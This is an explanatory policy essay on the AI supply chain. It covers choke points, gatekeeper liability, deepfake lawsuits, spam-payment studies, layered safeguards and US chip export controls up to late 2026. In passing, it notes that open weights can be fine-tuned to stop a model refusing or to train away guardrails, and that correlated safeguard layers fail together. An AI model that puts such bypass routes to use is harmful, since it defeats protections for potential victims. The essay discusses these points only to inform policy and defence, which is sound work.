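# Where to intervene in the AI supply chain: developer commitments, open release, technical guardrails and regulation compared

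## The AI supply chain and who acts at each stage

The AI supply chain is the sequence of actors and inputs that runs from computer chips to the final use of an AI model. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake sexual image of a real person), breaks into a company's network with an AI agent, or asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen relies on the companies that made the chips, ran the data centres, trained the model and made it available. Several of those companies had some chance to prevent the harm, and much of AI policy is about which of them should be required to act.

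An intervention point is a stage of the supply chain where an actor could prevent or limit a harm. Only some intervention points are also choke points, meaning that most instances of the harm must pass through them and few actors control them.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for American lawmakers, divides the AI supply chain into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. The stages are based on role, so one company can act at several. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and offers the public the Gemini chatbot.

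### From chips to users

Advanced AI models need specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. These companies decide who can buy. They see an order and a delivery address, but once the chips are installed, they know little about whether the buyer is using them to model the climate or design a weapon.

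Most developers rent their computing from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Cloud companies bill by use, so they already measure each customer's GPU hours and energy, and they can cut a customer off immediately. These measurements show how much computing a customer does but very little about what it is for. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that closer inspection could expose the customer's trade secrets.

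Data suppliers collect, label or license the text and images used to train models. Some scrape the web, and others, such as Scale AI, organise people to label examples. They know the material well and can exclude parts of it, but they cannot know how people will later use the finished model.

Model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, use chips and data to train models. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. The developer starts with arbitrary values and gives the model an example, such as a sentence with the next word hidden. A program measures the error in the model's prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating the process over an enormous body of data. The trained weights contain the model's abilities, so anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run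 the model without the original data. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for a fraction of the original cost. A business can fine-tune a model on its own records, but someone else can fine-tune one to produce pornography or to stop refusing requests.

The developer also decides how other people can access the model. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls. Users send requests, often through an application programming interface or API (a channel that lets other companies' software use the model), and receive only the answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model.

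What a developer can do after release depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. The developer of a hosted model can read requests, refuse some of them, close an account or quickly replace the model. It can do none of this to copies of an open-weight model that run elsewhere. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, conclude that API access leaves much more room for managing risk than full release. They also see a drawback to it. If only a few companies can produce the most capable models and all of them keep the weights, those companies gain a great deal of influence over everyone who builds on their models.

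Deployers offer a product or service that runs on a model, which they may or may not have trained themselves. OpenAI deploys its own models in ChatGPT, while Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's. (In the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is a business that uses an AI system in its work, and the company that sells the system is a "provider".) Deployers choose the interface, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request, and the conditions for opening an account. They know what the product is for, which no one further up the chain knows with confidence, but they may be unable to fix a fault in the underlying model. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguished between systems that a company builds in-house, systems that call someone else's API, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. Brown also warned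 that the small firms which often deal directly with the customer may lack the power, access or skill to address every risk.

Enabling platforms are the services through which an AI output takes effect in the world. Curl and Rozenshtein's examples are marketplaces such as Amazon, where a person or an AI agent might order chemicals; sites such as TaskRabbit, where people can be hired for errands; and social networks. App stores, payment companies and sites that host downloadable models are in a similar position. All of these are intermediaries, which carry, list, host or take payment for AI models and products without making them. An intermediary sees and records transactions, listings and posts, and can block them, but it often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

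End users come last in the supply chain. They know their own intentions, which would be useful information for everyone upstream, and they make the final decision to post a generated image or run generated code. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that users often have a limited view of the companies and processes behind the product they are using.

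Actors closer to the user's end of the chain therefore know more about what the AI is for, but there are also more of them to monitor. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that measures far upstream are blunt because they affect good and bad uses alike, while measures downstream can be precise but require far more monitoring.

### Real chains are networks

Real supply chains do not run in a single line through the seven stages. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) wrote software that searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 for dealings between organisations in the AI industry. After filtering, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links between them, including loops in which investment flows in both directions. In their data, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reaches OpenAI's models through a licence for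 Microsoft's cloud. So even for a hosted model, the developer may not be the only company that decides who gets access. A fuller map would presumably be more complex, because this one misses private deals and its coverage is densest around the 36 large model providers where the search started.

Meyers and colleagues criticize the AI Act on this point. The Act assigns duties along a chain of three layers: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system that contains it, and the deployers or other operators of that system. Its drafters began with purpose-built AI systems in mind and added the layer for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared midway through the legislative process. In practice, according to Meyers and colleagues, one product may draw on several models, and developers use large models to train smaller ones, which can inherit the risks of the original.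 Platforms such as Microsoft's Azure catalogue, with more than 1,700 models, fit none of the Act's roles well. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run such platforms, were among the paper's supporters, which is a reason to treat its advice on regulating them with caution. Its description of the supply chain agrees with what Cen and colleagues found independently.

The seven stages remain valid despite this criticism if one reads them as roles. One company may play four of these roles, and a request may pass through the same role twice.

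### Stage and instrument

People debating how to prevent AI harm usually compare voluntary commitments by developers, open release of models, technical guardrails, and regulation, which are different kinds of thing. Voluntary commitments and regulation, like lawsuits, are instruments for getting an actor at some stage of the supply chain to behave in a certain way. Open release is a decision a developer makes about its own model. A guardrail is a technical mechanism that makes a model or service refuse, filter or report harmful requests.

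The four interventions differ in kind, so they combine more often than they compete. A developer may install a guardrail because it promised to, because a statute requires it, or because it lost in court. Whether that guardrail holds then depends on whether the weights are published, since anyone who has them can try to train it away. It is therefore clearer to ask at which stage someone should act, and then with what instrument, than to ask whether to choose guardrails or regulation. Curl and Rozenshtein also treat the choice of actor and the choice of tool as separate questions, and they caution lawmakers against assuming that the tool should be regulation.

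According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), Minnesota has, since 1 August 2026, banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of people without their consent, and the companies behind them face fines of $500,000. The instrument here is a law, and it applies to deployers. Legislators could instead have applied the law to the people who use the apps, or used a different instrument against the companies, such as a right to sue.

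Some laws don't make clear which stage of the supply chain they apply to. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 technologies that contribute to AI-made intimate images and finds that several US states have criminalised the "creation" of such images without clearly or consistently defining the creator. The creator could be the person who typed the request, the company whose app passed it on, or the developer whose model generated the image.

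### One image, from training data to a phone

Suppose a teenager makes a fake nude image of a schoolmate. Most of the details in this example come from two American lawsuits, and nearly all are allegations. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises a complaint in Pennsylvania, where the families of 13 girls are suing a private school and a group of AI companies. Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that three teenagers in Tennessee are suing xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, over images made by a man or boy whom one of them knew.

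The image originates in the training data. A model can draw a convincing naked body because it has learned from pictures of naked bodies, which a data supplier or developer could have removed. Removing them would also have made the model less useful to artists and anatomy teachers, and if the weights were public, someone could have restored the ability by fine-tuning. The chip maker and the cloud company sold the computing power for the training. They could not have foreseen this image from the order, and could have prevented it only by stopping the model from being trained at all.

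The developer is next in the supply chain. The Tennessee offender used another company's app rather than xAI's chatbot, Grok. The plaintiffs allege that the app sent the image generation through xAI's servers, according to Quartz. If so, xAI hosted the model and could have refused each request. It could also have ended the app maker's licence. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of licensing its technology to app makers, often outside the United States, to "outsource the liability"; xAI did not respond to a request for comment. If the app maker had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on rented servers, the model's developer would not have seen the requests, and its last chance to intervene would have been before it released the weights.

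In July 2026, new plaintiffs added Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, to a class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material (Huo, 2026).

The app's maker was in the best position to see the misuse, because it received both an ordinary photograph of a girl and the request to digitally undress her. It could have rejected them, but a company whose product exists to undress people does not want to, which is why Minnesota turned to legislation. For material that is harmful in every context, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that joint and several liability may be appropriate, so that a victim could recover full damages from any one company in the production chain.

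Intermediaries could have acted both before and after the image was created. Beforehand, an app store could have refused to list such an app, and a payment company could have refused its business, though judging how well such refusals work requires evidence about those companies. Afterwards, the services used to share the image could have intervened. The Tennessee offender used Discord, Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026). Each service could have removed the files or closed his accounts, though by then other people might have kept copies.

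The user chose the photographs and could have stopped at any time. Some came from a yearbook and social media, and one girl had sent him others. Criminal law is the main instrument at this stage, but it tends to take effect late. Police arrested the Tennessee offender after he had made material of at least 18 other girls. In Pennsylvania, the families say, two pupils made about 350 images of at least 59 girls before pleading guilty to felony charges in March 2026.

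The school in the Pennsylvania case does not appear in any of the seven stages. The families say that it received an anonymous tip in November 2023 and failed to report or properly investigate it, and that the image-making went on until at least May 2024. The filing contains no response from the school. If the families are right, an adult outside the AI industry could have ended the image-making sooner by calling to report the tip.

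The image then reaches the victim. SFist (2026) reports that one of the Tennessee plaintiffs received a link to a Discord server and recognised many of the girls on it from her school. A victim can report the images, ask for their removal and go to court, but she may not know whom to sue. The Pennsylvania families have had to use the name "John Doe AI Companies 1-10" for the companies whose tools allegedly made the pictures.

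## What makes a stage a choke point

Governments often have trouble punishing or deterring the person who causes a harm. A hacker may be anonymous and abroad, and a teenager with an image app may not expect to get caught. Lawmakers then require someone the wrongdoer depends on, such as a bank or a software supplier, to stop helping. Legal scholars call this party a gatekeeper.

Kurt Lewin introduced the term "gatekeeper" in 1947 for the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table, according to *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010). *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) turned the idea into a theory of gatekeeper liability, which is legal liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant who will not sign a company's accounts may stop a fraud that investigators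 know nothing about.

A company refused by one accountant might hire another, so not every gatekeeper is a choke point. How much a refusal achieves depends on how many alternatives the wrongdoer has and how hard it is to switch. Computer scientists have measured both for email spam.

### Following spam to the bank

Spam that advertises pills or fake watches depends on a long commercial chain. The spammer usually works on commission for a seller, who runs the online shop. Between them they need computers to send the email, a domain name, a web server, a bank that accepts card payments and a supplier to ship the goods. In 2011, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this whole chain in *Click Trajectories* to find where spammers had the fewest alternatives.

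The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the advertised sites and grouped pages with similar code, which let them link 69,002 domains to 45 sellers of pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card for each, and worked with the card issuer to find out which bank had received the money. They were able to identify the bank for 76 of these purchases.

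Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised. That percentage reflects the volume of spam for each seller, not revenue, which the team could not see. It also relies on the assumption that all of a seller's sites used the same bank. The repeat purchases supported this, with two exceptions.

| What the seller needs | Concentration in the study | Alternatives | Cost of switching |
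|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% of domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 per name in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider had just over 10% of web servers | Thousands of providers and millions of hacked computers | As little as $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks served over 95% of advertised goods | Few banks willing to take high-risk sellers | Setup fees and days or weeks of delay |

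Judging by the last two columns, the registrar with almost 40% of the domains was not a choke point, despite its large share. Bank accounts were more of a choke point. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four months after the main study, and although many sellers changed banks in that time, only one new bank appeared.

### Seven tests

The spam study compared stages mainly by the number of alternatives at each one and the cost of replacement. Seven tests allow a fuller comparison, and the banks are a convenient example for applying them.

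A stage is necessary if the harm has to pass through it. Spam shops needed card payments because their customers expected to pay by card. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up to the spam study, cites records from one large online pharmacy that earned over 95% of its revenue from card payments. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake with free software on a home computer pays nobody, so that harm does not pass through a payment stage.

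A stage is concentrated when few actors control it and new ones could not easily replace them. The three banks met both conditions, and similarly few companies make advanced AI chips. Apps built on AI models are not concentrated, because a developer who loses one app from a store can publish another under a new name.

Whether a stage is a choke point also depends on whether those who control it can tell harmful use from harmless use. Card payments carry a code for the type of business, and in the original study most spam sellers used the correct one. The code showed that a shop sold software, but someone had to make a test purchase to find out that the software was counterfeit. Cyberattacks are harder to identify, because a request to find security flaws in a program may read the same whether it comes from the owner or an intruder.

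An actor also needs the power to stop the harm and, ideally, to undo it. A bank can close an account, and it commonly holds back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days so that it can refund customers. Few AI harms are so easy to reverse. No one can delete every copy of a deepfake or recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. For such harms, Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable than remedies.

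The banks' greatest weakness as a choke point was that they were hard to reach by law. The three main ones were in Azerbaijan, Latvia and the Caribbean, where selling the goods might not have been a crime. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that the American banks issuing customers' credit cards could refuse certain kinds of payment to a list of foreign banks. Researchers could update the list through test purchases faster than sellers could open new accounts. Even where the law applies, Curl and Rozenshtein recommend checking whether anyone can observe compliance and whether an agency has the money and expertise to enforce the rule. They add that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity.

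The actor must also have an incentive to use its power. Spam was profitable for the banks that accepted it, since a high-risk seller might pay its bank or processor 10% or more of each sale, while a shop with low-risk customers might pay less than 2%. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists such financial dependence among the well-known flaws of gatekeeper liability, along with gatekeepers' tendency to put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. In June 2011, Visa countered the banks' incentive with stricter rules and larger fines for those that served sellers of counterfeit goods. An AI company that charges for each request faces a milder version of this conflict, because it loses revenue whenever it closes a paying customer's account.

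The last test is how much an intervention harms legitimate users. If American card issuers had refused all pharmacy payments to a bank in Latvia, any honest pharmacy at that bank would have lost its American customers too. According to *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, American courts and lawmakers worried about such collateral damage when they dealt with companies that carry, host or index other people's content. Laidlaw makes the more basic criticism that traditional gatekeeper theory treats the people at the gate only as possible wrongdoers and overlooks their rights to free expression, privacy and association. In biology, the people at the gate include vaccine researchers, who may need the same information about a virus as someone who wants to make a weapon.

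A stage is a choke point if it is necessary and concentrated among a few actors. The other five tests determine whether an actor there can and will use that position, and with what drawbacks.

### What happened when sellers lost their banks

Levchenko and colleagues had only predicted that action against the banks would work. In late 2011, companies whose products the spammers were counterfeiting began to try it. An investigator would buy something from a spam shop to identify its bank account, and the brand owner would complain to the card network. The network would press the bank to act and fine it if it refused. McCoy and colleagues compared about 170 of these complaints with their records of 676 attempted purchases from 40 sellers over two years.

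In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint, but the seller usually stayed in business. Among 48 accounts that had drawn complaints and gone out of use, the seller's next sale went through a different bank 69% of the time. In 21% of cases, the researchers never managed to buy from the seller again. For accounts that closed without a complaint, the figures were 45% and 18%. Complaints therefore seem to have forced sellers to change banks much more often than to shut down, at least during the study. The 21% may slightly overstate how many sellers shut down, since some had learned to recognise and refuse test purchases.

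But changing banks was expensive. The old bank could keep the money it had held back, in many cases over $1 million, and the seller lost sales while looking for a replacement. Repeated complaints made these costs unbearable. In November 2011 Microsoft began to complain about sellers of counterfeit software, and the campaign covered every seller and every new account they opened. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, reported that 90% of these businesses had folded.

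Online pharmacies faced a less thorough campaign and mostly survived by adapting. The share of their payments carrying the wrong business code rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% by mid-2012, with pills passed off as cosmetics or groceries. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification to keep investigators out, which also drove away customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Two software sellers kept their bank accounts by dropping the products of the company that was complaining.

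A similar campaign targeted "booter" services, which charge a fee to flood a website with traffic until it goes offline. Most customers paid through PayPal, so researchers and law enforcement worked to cut the services off from it. Krebs on Security (2015) reported that the share of booters still active dropped from 70–80% to around 50% within a day or two, and eventually to about 10%. More than half a dozen switched to Bitcoin but had far fewer active customers afterwards.

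Whether blocking works in these cases depends on displacement, the share of blocked users who obtain the same capability by another route. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, could study it directly because someone had hacked and leaked the customer database of a booter called VDOS. They found that customers who had used PayPal or another regulated payment method were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Some may have gone to a different booter instead, which VDOS's records would not show. Still, the result suggests that many users give up even when the alternative is only moderately inconvenient.

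### Choosing who should be responsible

Even if a party could prevent a harm, the law should not necessarily require it to do so. Kraakman's 1986 definition already includes one condition, that the wrongdoer needs the third party's cooperation. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a survey of research on when one party should pay for another's wrongs, adds two more. The survey deals mostly with employers and employees, but its reasoning also applies to other third parties.

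One condition is that penalties do not deter the wrongdoer enough. A person who cannot pay damages has too little reason to be careful, so it may help to make a wealthier party liable as well. The other condition is that this party can monitor the wrongdoer. If it cannot, liability will do little to make anyone more careful. Liability may still reduce harm, because a company that must pay for the damage its business causes will probably do less of that business.

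Liability can also discourage the monitoring it is meant to encourage. Under strict liability, a company pays for a harm however careful it was. Kraakman reports an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that such a company may choose not to look for misconduct, because whatever it finds could become evidence against it. An AI developer that searched its logs for dangerous requests could face this problem. The usual remedy is a negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable steps. This removes the reason not to look, but a company that meets the standard no longer pays for any harm that still occurs. Arlen and Kraakman have therefore considered combining a duty to monitor with some strict liability for harm that occurs despite the monitoring.

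Under the tort law principle of the least-cost avoider, when several parties could have prevented the same harm, liability should fall on whoever could have done so most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein apply it to the case of a user who follows false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the information could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it with a doctor. They conclude that reasonable people will disagree about who was best placed to act.

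Some invented numbers show why. Suppose bad medical advice from a product causes $100 of harm per user. The deployer can add a warning for $10 per user that prevents half of the harm, and the developer can retrain the model for $40 per user and prevent 90% of it. The warning prevents more harm per dollar, but it leaves a total cost of $60 ($10 for the warning and $50 of remaining harm), while retraining leaves a total of $50 ($40 plus $10). If both act, and the warning also halves the harm that remains after retraining, the total is $55. The developer is therefore the slightly better choice, but if retraining cost $55, the deployer would be. A court would rarely know any of these numbers.

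Kraakman explains that whether an employer or an employee is liable at first matters little if both can pay and can cheaply agree by contract to shift the cost between them. A large developer and a large deployer may well be in that position, but neither can make such an agreement with an anonymous attacker. For deliberate misuse, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the principle may point to the user, who chose to cause the harm. That is fair, but it brings back the difficulty that led lawmakers to turn to gatekeepers.

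### Why upstream measures are blunt

The right stage also depends on how much an actor must know to recognise the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein contrast child sexual abuse material with satire. Abuse material is harmful regardless of who makes it or why, so a company that runs an image generator can refuse every request for it without needing more information.

Whether a fake video of a politician is harmful depends on its context. It is satire on a comedy site with an obvious joke in the caption, but it could mislead voters if someone sent it to them as news the night before an election. The developer of the video generator might receive an identical request in both cases. The social network that carries the video can see the caption, the account and the audience, so it has a much better chance of telling the two apart. Legislators have trouble with this distinction too. Federal courts blocked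 election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because they were broad enough to discourage parody and satire.

Few AI capabilities are harmful in every context. A model that writes phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) uses the same skill to write marketing copy. Child abuse images are always harmful, but even there the model relies on an ability to draw people that has many ordinary uses. The case for acting regardless of context is therefore strongest at a stage where someone can see the request or the image, and it gets weaker further upstream.

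Acting downstream requires monitoring, which is expensive and intrudes on users' privacy. Smaller companies may lack the staff to do it or see no benefit in it. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that if it's also easy to enter the business, rules that bind only the established companies may push users towards less scrupulous ones.

### How much a block prevents

A simple calculation brings several of these tests together. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that 90% of attempts at some harm pass through a certain stage (coverage), and that the company there recognises and blocks 80% of those (detection). It stops 72 of every 100 attempts. If 60% of the blocked users then succeed by another route (displacement), about 43 of the 72 cause the harm anyway. The share of harm prevented is

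coverage × detection × (1 − displacement) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, or about 29%.

Perfect detection would raise this only to 36%, while halving displacement to 30% would raise it to 50%. But the company can usually improve its detection and has little control over displacement, which depends on what others offer.

Whether 29% is worth having depends on the harm. For sexual deepfakes in schools, it would spare many victims, and displacement might be lower than 60% because casual users give up easily. For biological weapons, a single success could be catastrophic, and the people who keep looking for another route after a refusal are probably the most determined.

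Defenders can also place several layers of protection along the same route. If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks pass all three. That figure depends heavily on the layers being independent.

Layers fail together when they share a weakness. Suppose that 5% of attacks use a disguise that fools all three layers, and that each layer independently misses enough other attacks to bring its failure rate to 10%. Testing each layer separately would still show a 10% failure rate, but about 5% of attacks would pass all three, 50 times the 0.1% expected if all failures were independent. AI safeguards could share such a weakness if, for instance, developers trained them on the same examples. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud, criticises earlier research for overlooking a similar connection among the lawyers, bankers and accountants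 who work on one deal. An accountant who relies on a lawyer's opinion, for example, may repeat the lawyer's mistake. To estimate how well layers work together, a tester has to take the attacks that got past one layer and try them on the next.

Parallel routes are an even bigger problem. Suppose the three layers are fully independent again, but half of the attackers have another route with no protection, such as an open-weight model they can run themselves. That half all get through, as do 0.1% of the others, for a total of about 50%. Adding a fourth layer to the protected route would leave the total at about 50%. Closing the unprotected route to one in five of the attackers who have it would reduce the total to about 40%.

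## Chips and cloud computing

Training an advanced model, whether hosted or open-weight, takes a great deal of computing power. A government that controlled computing power could therefore in theory affect every route at once, including those with no protection downstream. Researchers call this approach compute governance.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the most capable AI needs many specialised chips, that very few companies make these chips, and that governments can find, count and withhold them. Control over chips therefore gives some control over who can build the most capable models.

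### The case for controlling chips

The computing power used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, according to Sastry and colleagues. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) puts the total increase over 13 years at a factor of 350 million. Models have improved fairly predictably as developers have used more computing power.

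Chips are also physical objects, unlike the other ingredients of AI. Once an algorithm or a dataset is public, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever has it can cut off other users' access. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Large clusters are hard to hide because 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, though they concede that someone could hide one underground or inside another industrial site.

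The supply chain is narrow at three steps in particular. The shares below come from Sastry and colleagues and are several years old.

| Step | Leading company | Share | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing GPUs for data centres | NVIDIA | Over 90% (sources from 2021 and 2023) | Still the leader, but losing China to local chips |
| Manufacturing other companies' most advanced chips (10 nanometres and below) | TSMC | About 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest | Still the largest contract chipmaker |
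| Making extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | 100% | Still the only supplier |

A government with this kind of control could keep a register of chips, make cloud companies report large training runs, or require several parties to approve a run before it starts. Some of these ideas still need basic research.

Sastry and colleagues do not go so far as to equate control over chips with control over dangerous models. They list small, specialised models with dangerous abilities among the weaknesses of compute governance, and they advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

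### Dangerous models get cheaper

Chip controls can delay the development of a dangerous level of ability without preventing it, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level with less computing. If a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips to train today and the number needed halves every year, an equally capable model would take 625 chips after five years (20,000 ÷ 2⁵), which many more organisations could afford. These numbers are invented, but any steady improvement has this effect.

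The delay's value depends on how others use it. Software companies could fix security flaws before attackers have models that find them. A pathogen would be just as dangerous five years later, so a delay helps against biological weapons only if other defences improve in the meantime.

Distillation can make the delay much shorter. It means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. With access to the teacher's weights, the developer can also use the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next word. After "the first symptom is", for instance, a medical model might give "fever" 70%, "rash" 20% and "cough" 10%. The training program adjusts the student to reduce

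−Σ p log q,

where p is the teacher's probability for a word, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. This quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student learns more from them than from the single word "fever", because they also contain information about the alternatives.

A small "student" model can be trained on the outputs of a large "teacher" model without repeating the teacher's enormous training run. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models made by fine-tuning existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. A student usually remains weaker than its teacher overall, but it may be good enough for someone who wants help with one harmful task. When the teacher is a hosted model, its developer is more likely than any chip maker to notice someone collecting answers in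 bulk.

Running a trained model requires far less computing than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Small image generators run on the graphics card of a gaming PC, and no government could withdraw all of those cards.

Computing power still limits the scale of misuse. Most AI computing already goes into running models rather than training them. NVIDIA put the share at 80 to 90%, and Google estimated that running models took 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. An attacker who wants thousands of AI agents working at once needs many more chips than one who wants a single agent. Restricting chips might therefore make an attack smaller even where it could not prevent one.

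### What happened when the US restricted chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the largest practical test of the argument, although they aim to slow China's military and technological progress rather than to prevent any one kind of misuse.

The early rules had technical gaps. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that officials underestimated how far developers could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips. Officials also relied heavily on limits on how fast chips exchange data, and manufacturers could understate that speed or let customers adjust it after the sale. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although the controls had aimed to keep China's chipmakers from getting below 14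 to 16 nanometres.

Smuggling is another gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis has data indicating that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be more than a million chips at about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, the figure implied by Sastry and colleagues' example. The number would be lower if many are newer models that draw more power. The estimate is second-hand and hard to check, but even a fraction of that number would be enough for a large training run.

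To counter smuggling, Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion, such as a signal that verifies their location or audits at the buyer's premises. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection doesn't depend on any. In November 2026, negotiators were considering including the Act in the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, citing Politico).

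Until recently, Chinese companies could also legally get around the controls by renting the chips abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The Chinese company iFlytek, for example, rented access to NVIDIA's A100 chips, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

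### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will rent out a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. A data centre that starts renting to such companies after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

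The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines the speed of a chip's calculations with the number of bits in each. An H200, a powerful NVIDIA chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. A leading training run needs far more chips than that, but 760 could run perhaps 20 copies of a large model, at a few dozen chips per copy.

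The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. A company might therefore stay below it by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would be impractical for a single large training run, because the chips constantly exchange data, but it would work for running separate copies of a finished model.

Data centres that already rent out more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this requirement. The rule also formally removes the previous administration's unenforced controls, including one on the export of model weights.

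Direct sales to China became easier in the same year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for certain chips, including the H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to keep unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.

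Few of these chips have gone into use on the mainland. NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company did not explain why. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips now dominate the country's market.

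Withholding chips gives a government less power over a country that is developing its own supply. The controls probably strengthened China's incentive to do this, although Beijing might have wanted to anyway. China still depends on American chips, since its companies were renting them abroad on a large scale when the November rule arrived. But the concentration of supply that makes chips look like a choke point may not last, especially if governments exploit it aggressively.

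### What cloud companies can do that chip makers cannot

A cloud company can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler. The site went offline immediately and returned about five weeks later with another host. An AI company that lost access to thousands of linked chips would probably need longer to replace them, but someone running a single small model could move in an afternoon.

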